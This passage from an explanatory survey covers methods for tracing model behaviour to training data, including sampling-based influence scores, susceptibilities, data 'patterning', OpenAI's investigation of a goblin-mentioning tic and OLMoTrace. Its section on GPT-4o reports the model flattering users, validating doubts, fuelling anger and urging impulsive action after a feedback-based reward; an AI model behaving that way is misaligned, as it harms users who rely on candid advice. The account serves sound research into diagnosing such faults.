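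where the batch gradient is the average over a small random batch and ε is now the step size. The gradient moves the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards θ̂, and the noise keeps them moving. After each step, the program runs the altered model on all the training examples and queries under study and records the losses. After a few hundred steps or more, it calculates the covariances from these records. It often divides each covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation, because examples whose loss varies a lot would otherwise dominate.

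The pull γ acts like damping. In the four-number example, γ = 1 reduces the variance from ¼ to ⅕, and the predicted change shrinks from −1.5 to −1.2. The factor nβ sets the effective number of examples in the posterior. Kreer and colleagues set nβ to 200 and γ to 10,000 in their main test, on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. With these values, the pull is stronger than the data in every direction where the average loss has a curvature below 50. If the pull dominated in every direction, the covariance would be close to a plain dot product of gradients, and the method would lose the curvature information it was meant to capture.

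The experimenter also has to choose the step size, the batch size, the number of separate sampling runs, the length of each run and how many early samples to discard. Most of these choices have no established rule.

They can even affect whether an example appears to help or harm. In the sampling method, loss on a photograph of a lemon rose and fell with loss on certain training images of oranges, which implies that the oranges help. EK-FAC gave those images the opposite sign. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different resolutions, since training on oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. They propose testing this by varying the sampler's settings, but have not yet done so systematically.

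### Accuracy and cost compared with EK-FAC

On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues retrained a network with about two million parameters on 100 random subsets and computed linear datamodeling scores. They repeated the experiment five times. The sampling method matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, with slightly higher scores on small datasets and slightly lower scores on large ones. Both scored higher than gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK used only one model here and normally averages over several.

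The scores varied widely between the five repetitions, but the methods mostly agreed within each one. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Their printed formula ranks the queries within each retrained model, whereas Park and colleagues rank the subsets for each query. The scores Kreer and colleagues report therefore shouldn't be compared with those in other papers.

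The sampling method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.221, gradient similarity 0.198 and the sampling method 0.110, its best score after a wide search over settings. The researchers attribute the low score to the sampler and expect better settings to close the gap.

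The method's advantage is speed when there are few examples to score. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested (up to 2.8 billion parameters) and needed the same amount of memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time fitting its approximation of the curvature, which an engineer can save and reuse for later queries. On the small CIFAR-10 network, where the fit is quick, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as sampling. Retraining the larger models to check the scores would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows how accurate sampling was on them.

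Sampling takes a lot of computation on a large corpus because the program has to run the model on every example after every step. With the 2,000 samples used in the speed test, scoring the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take 730 billion runs of the model. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens and about 3 billion parameters among the method's current limits.

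Sampling is better suited than EK-FAC to fine detail because it can compare every token in the training examples with every token in the queries at once, while EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". Sampling also works at any checkpoint. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies it during training, but warns against comparing absolute scores from different checkpoints because the sampled neighbourhood changes too.

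### Susceptibilities

The covariance formula also applies to other changes in the data and other measurements. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow the physicists' term susceptibility, which describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. Suppose the training data shift slightly from the usual mixture towards some other text, such as computer code, and h is the size of the shift. The susceptibility of a measurement φ is

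χ = (1/nβ) × dE[φ]/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the other text minus the loss on the usual mixture. If the shift adds weight to one training example and φ is the loss on a query, this is the Bayesian influence function again.

Baker and colleagues choose a φ that measures how much the overall loss rises when only the weights of a single attention head vary. They then calculate the head's susceptibility to each token in its context and subtract the head's average. A negative result means that changes to the head which make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict that token. A positive result suggests that the head suppresses it.

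They tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. For each layer, they made a table with a row for every sampled token and a column for every head, and extracted its principal components. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It was similar for all the heads and separated tokens that start words from tokens that end them.

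The second component accounted for less than 2% of the variance but was more informative. It divided the heads into two groups, one of which was exactly the induction circuit, a set of heads that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, these heads raise the probability of "cat" when "the" comes up again. The same division appeared in four separately trained models. The third component partly matched heads that predict closing brackets.

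Experiments that disabled heads one at a time had already identified both groups of heads, so this result mainly served to check the method. It also linked the circuit to the text it responds to, which disabling a head doesn't do directly. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) shows that a per-token susceptibility is proportional to the effect of giving that token extra weight in its context, so each entry in the table is a small attribution score. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the token clusters in that paper's analysis of Pythia-14M matched sparse autoencoder features from a model five times the size.

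Each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to analyse one checkpoint of a model with 410 million parameters, and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. They don't expect principal components alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet invert the calculation to choose training data, a method they call patterning. The table χ gives the change in internal measurements that a small change in the data would cause, and its pseudoinverse gives the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired internal change. If the desired change depends only weakly on the data, the method requires a large shift in the data, and if no available example affects it, no reweighting can produce it.

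They first tried to control the induction circuit. The second component had scored every training token by its connection with the circuit. They trained new models in which the most strongly connected tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss, with four models for each setting. At zero, the circuit barely formed. At four, it formed earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the tokens were mostly in repeated phrases, and a simple text search might have found many of the same ones. As a side effect, the models trained at zero also responded differently to numbers and parts of words.

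A harder test used a task from earlier work by Saphra and others, in which a transformer has to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. The network can learn a nested rule, which accepts only strings in which every bracket closes properly, or a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fit all the training data, because it leaves out strings such as "))((", on which they disagree. Which rule a network learns depends partly on the random seed.

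Wang and Murfet took networks that had learned each rule and calculated how extra weight on each training string would change λ for each solution. To favour the nested rule, they would add strings that raise λ more for counting than for nesting. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". They raised λ for the nested solution, so adding them should favour counting.
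- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of either kind and spend most of their length with more brackets closed than opened. Wang and Murfet expected them to raise λ for counting and so favour nesting.

For each dataset, 100 new networks were trained and then tested on the strings left out of training. A network that follows the nested rule scores near 1 on these strings, and one that counts scores near 0. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.310. Adding almost-nested strings to the training data lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 networks counted. Adding almost-equal strings raised the average to 0.497.

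Both rules reject every added string, so reading the new data would have given little reason to expect either result. However, only the first result occurred for the predicted reason. The almost-equal strings were predicted to raise λ for the counting solution, but they lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

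### Physical data

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets whose statistics depend on a physical quantity the experimenter controls. In one, each site of a 16 × 16 lattice is occupied with probability h, and the dataset keeps only lattices with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate these lattices one site at a time from data with h between 0.35 and 0.6.

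Most sites in a lattice don't affect whether a path exists, so Hitchcock and colleagues looked at the critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. Their contribution to the susceptibility was highest at low h, where lattices are sparse. The researchers inferred that sparse lattices are best for learning about paths, presumably because they offer few alternative routes. To check, they retrained the model on data weighted towards low or high h. It learned to produce connected paths faster with sparse lattices and more slowly with dense ones. The loss, the gradient size and a gradient dot product predicted this less clearly, although the dot product showed a similar pattern.

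The other experiment used simulated particles colliding in a box. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how a transformer's attention heads would respond to data with stronger collisions. Early in training, such data would have raised the expected loss. This effect reversed sign at about the time the model's error on colliding particles dropped sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change, so the result depended on choosing the right component. They chose attention heads because no other part of the model moves information between particles. They tested only these two synthetic systems and did not systematically check how the sampler's settings affected the results.

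### What the tools owe to the theory

The covariance formula holds for both regular and singular models, and statisticians had already used it under the name "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife". The influence scores, the analysis of attention heads and both physical experiments need only this formula and a sampler, so researchers could have calculated the same numbers without knowing singular learning theory. The theory did give them a reason to study the neighbourhood of a trained model instead of its Hessian, and it connects the measurements on attention heads with the learning coefficient.

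The bracket experiment depends on the theory, because Wang and Murfet chose the strings by their effect on λ. They also had to assume that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, which they call a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Experiments by Valle-Perez and colleagues with random parameter draws support this hypothesis, but the original bracket data suggest that it is only roughly true. If each network were a draw from the posterior, a difference of 1 in λ would make one rule thousands of times as common as the other after thousands of examples, but both rules appeared regularly. Either the two rules had almost equal values of λ, or the theory predicts the direction of a shift better than its size.

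The sampler may also misrepresent the posterior near the trained model. Kreer and colleagues note that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks, although Hitchcock and colleagues cite tests in which this kind of sampling recovered the local geometry.

Even a perfect local sampler would describe only models close to the trained one, so it would have the same difficulty as classical influence functions in predicting the result of retraining from scratch. Wang and Murfet could predict this result because they already had networks that followed each rule and could sample around both. A developer who wants to prevent a behaviour that no model has yet learned has no such network to sample around.

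## Tracing faults and outputs of deployed models to their training

When a fault appears in a deployed model, its developer can examine real conversations, the scores the model's answers received during training, and the training data. In 2026 OpenAI used all three to trace an odd habit of ChatGPT to a likely cause. Its investigators counted words, compared scores and searched text, but reported no influence estimates or retraining experiments.

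### A habit of mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

No evaluation detected ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. OpenAI gives no base rate, so the percentages don't show how common either word had become.

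Employees and users noticed a larger increase a few months later, with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included an instruction to use playful language and a statement that the strangeness of the world "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

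Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the traffic but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 27 times their share of the traffic. The other responses made up 97.5% of the traffic and contained 33.3% of the mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI argues that if the word "goblin" had become generally fashionable on the internet, its use would have spread more evenly. The ratio counts against that explanation, but it doesn't show that training caused the habit. The prompt alone might make any model mention goblins, or people who choose a nerdy assistant might ask more questions about fantasy games. An experimenter could rule out the second possibility by asking the same model the same questions with and without the prompt.

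The growth over time is better evidence of a change in the model. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* cites OpenAI's chart of the personalities, which shows that goblin mentions rose by 3,881%, or about 40-fold, under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same, it can't explain a 40-fold rise by itself.

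### The reward for being nerdy

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches a model to follow a personality. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

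Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that tasks about fantasy simply get higher scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and creatures were equally likely to score higher or lower in each, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1% of the time.

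The comparison still doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and those may have raised the reward instead. OpenAI could test this without training anything, by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in each answer and scoring the answer again. If the reward favours playfulness in general, it could still encourage other tics after a filter removed the creature words.

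The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, as we would expect if training had made the model favour the word in general. A language model gives every candidate token a score s, and the token's probability is proportional to eˢ. Raising the score of "goblin" by 1.4 multiplies a small probability by about four, whether it started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 80,000. As with insecure code, the model would have had to learn an extra condition to limit the habit to the Nerdy prompt, and the reward did not penalise goblins elsewhere.

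However, another part of training could have made the word more frequent in both conditions. The increases in PC Gamer's figures also differ greatly between personalities, so the habit did not spread evenly through the released models. OpenAI does not reconcile the two results.

### The proposed feedback loop

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop made the tic more common from one model to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then fine-tune on some of the model's answers, which makes the tic even more likely.

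A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI found that words like "goblin" were concentrated in one personality, that one reward signal scored outputs containing them higher, that their use rose in parallel during training, and that they appeared in the fine-tuning data. It inferred that the reward started the rise and the fine-tuning data spread it. The second inference has less support, because OpenAI doesn't say how many examples contained the words or compare the data with that of earlier models. Finding the words in the data shows only that the data resembles the model's outputs. This account also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from, since reinforcement learning can only reward words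 that a model already sometimes writes. OpenAI allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

The later models don't settle the matter. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions, retiring it should remove most of them even if the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The prompt can't have caused that increase, but either the reward or the fine-tuning data could have, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the problem.

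For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction tells the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

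OpenAI could test the loop directly by fine-tuning two copies of one checkpoint without the Nerdy reward. The first copy would train on an earlier model's answers, including their mentions of goblins. The second would train on the same answers with every creature metaphor replaced by a different metaphor. If the loop is real, the first copy should mention goblins more often than the second without the Nerdy prompt, on average over several training runs. Repeating both runs with the reward would show how much it adds. OpenAI's actual repair removed the reward and the data together, so the absence of goblins in a later model's answers would not show which of them mattered.

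If the two copies mentioned goblins equally often, the result would be ambiguous, because a model's answers can pass on a preference without mentioning it, an effect called subliminal learning. A third copy, fine-tuned on answers from a model that never received the Nerdy reward, would help to resolve the ambiguity.

Other researchers have made the corresponding comparison for a reward. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judge models with different traits score every answer. The experimenters split one judge's score into c, the average of the two scores, and s, half the difference between them, and train on

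r = c + αs.

At α = 1, the reward is that judge's ordinary score, and the judge's trait passes to the model in training. At α = 0, the trait did not transfer in either setting tested, though the model still learned the format of the task. Since s made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, a small component of a reward can be responsible for a trait. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's own models.

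### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had to explain a more serious fault. An update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

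OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, said the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

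OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and gave no measurements for it. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal is a plausible cause. Memory is a less well-supported cause, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so it showed only that the fault came from something in the update.

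OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Separate tests can miss a fault that appears only in combination. Suppose the rewards favour a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 towards flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer is still ahead by 0.4, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Removing either change would fix the fault, so neither can sensibly be singled out as the cause. Duplicate documents create the opposite problem, since removing only one of them has no effect. OpenAI reported no experiment covering every combination of its changes. With three changes, that would require training eight models, and more to average out the randomness of training.

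OpenAI also explains why its tests missed the fault. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, as the new reward did, so a model that pleases people too much will tend to do well on them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

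Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. These tests can catch sycophancy in later models, but they would not have revealed the goblins.

### Searching trillions of tokens for exact matches

Both investigations needed records that only OpenAI had. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo models along with their training data, and lets anyone search that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training.

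Reading that much text for each response would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array, which *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) had adapted to text collections of this size. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The suffixes of "the cat saw the dog", sorted alphabetically, are as follows.

| Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
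| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

The index stores the text and the numbers in the left column. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the sorted list, like the two suffixes here that start with "the". A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

The same search also finds partial matches. The phrase "the dog barked" doesn't occur in the text, but alphabetically it would come right after "the dog". The suffix with the longest match is always next to that position, so the program only has to check the neighbours to find that the longest match is "the dog". At 7 bytes per token, the index for 4.6 trillion tokens takes up about 32 terabytes, and the program can leave it on disk.

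OLMoTrace processes a response in five steps.

1. It runs this search from every token of the response and keeps the longest matches. A match has to consist of whole words and can't continue past the end of a sentence or line. The program drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus have a product of one in a billion, while five that each make up a fiftieth have a product about three times as large. The shorter but rarer phrase therefore ranks higher.
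3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the search query, and highlights the matches from the more relevant documents more strongly.

The search and retrieval in the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average, without graphics processors, in a test on 98 conversations with an average response of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues also had a language model rate the results for relevance, and it rated 63% of the top documents and 55% of the top five as on topic.

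### What an exact match means

OLMoTrace matched OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair to documents in the training data. A user can follow a link to the web page and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not interpret the matched documents as having a causal effect on the output or as supporting evidence for it. They chose exact matching partly because they expect similar text to be influential, but they did not test this.

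Another of their examples is harder to interpret. OLMo solved a maths competition problem, and one line of its solution occurs word for word in the fine-tuning data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMo could have memorised this line or learned the formula and applied it.

Short matches are common even in text that nobody copied. In the earlier work on the index, Liu, Min and others compared new documents written by people with 360 billion tokens of other text, after removing documents that overlapped too much. For at least half of the tokens in the new documents, the preceding six or more tokens also appeared in the same order in the other text. A match of six tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model copied a phrase, and even weaker when the corpus is more than ten times as large.

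*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study how OLMo makes moral judgements in different languages, and found little word-for-word overlap between the model's responses and its training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's small share may partly reflect its length. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so it would contribute few matching tokens even if the model copied it entirely from the training data.

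Small changes to a text can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on excerpts of 7 tokens, because excerpts that short rarely contain a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method's. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated programs.

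Choosing ten documents at random could make a habit like the goblins hard to explain. The data from OLMo's last stages of training, which shape its style most directly, contain 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the total. If a phrase occurs in 1,000 web pages and 10 fine-tuning examples, a random choice of ten documents would include a fine-tuning example only about one time in ten. Text search also can't find rewards, because they are scores and don't appear as text in the corpus.

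### Who can look, and what they look for

OLMoTrace works for any model whose operator has the full training data, so OpenAI could build such an index. Outsiders can't, because these data are often proprietary, as Liu and colleagues note. Where the data are open, outsiders can also use methods other than exact matching. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers used influence functions to look for the origins of a model's social reasoning. Ai2 (2026) also reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's open data and tools for the later stages of training to trace unwanted behaviour.

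Outsiders could learn much less about the goblins. They could count the creatures in their own conversations and read the instruction in Codex, which Mother Jones says Wired reported the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction showed that OpenAI was suppressing the habit, but it did not mention a reward for nerdiness. Nobody outside the company can check the 76.2% figure or repeat the search of the fine-tuning data. Nor can outsiders check the explanation for GPT-4o, which also came from the company responsible for the fault.

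A company also decides which faults to explain. Users had already noticed both of these faults, and the goblins were mostly harmless, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often developers can trace hidden or embarrassing faults. In September 2026 OpenAI published six more incidents and a policy for reporting others. It aims to publish whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Be Transparent Only If Asked*). This should reduce the bias towards faults with a tidy explanation, though OpenAI still chooses what to report.

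Even a developer with full access has to know what to search for. The first count included goblins because one researcher had happened to see a few. A program could instead compare the frequency of every word between one model and the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would flag about 2,500 words, and many real changes would only reflect new topics of conversation. A stricter threshold would help find tics such as "goblin" but would be much less useful for sycophancy, because a model can agree with a user too readily in ordinary words.
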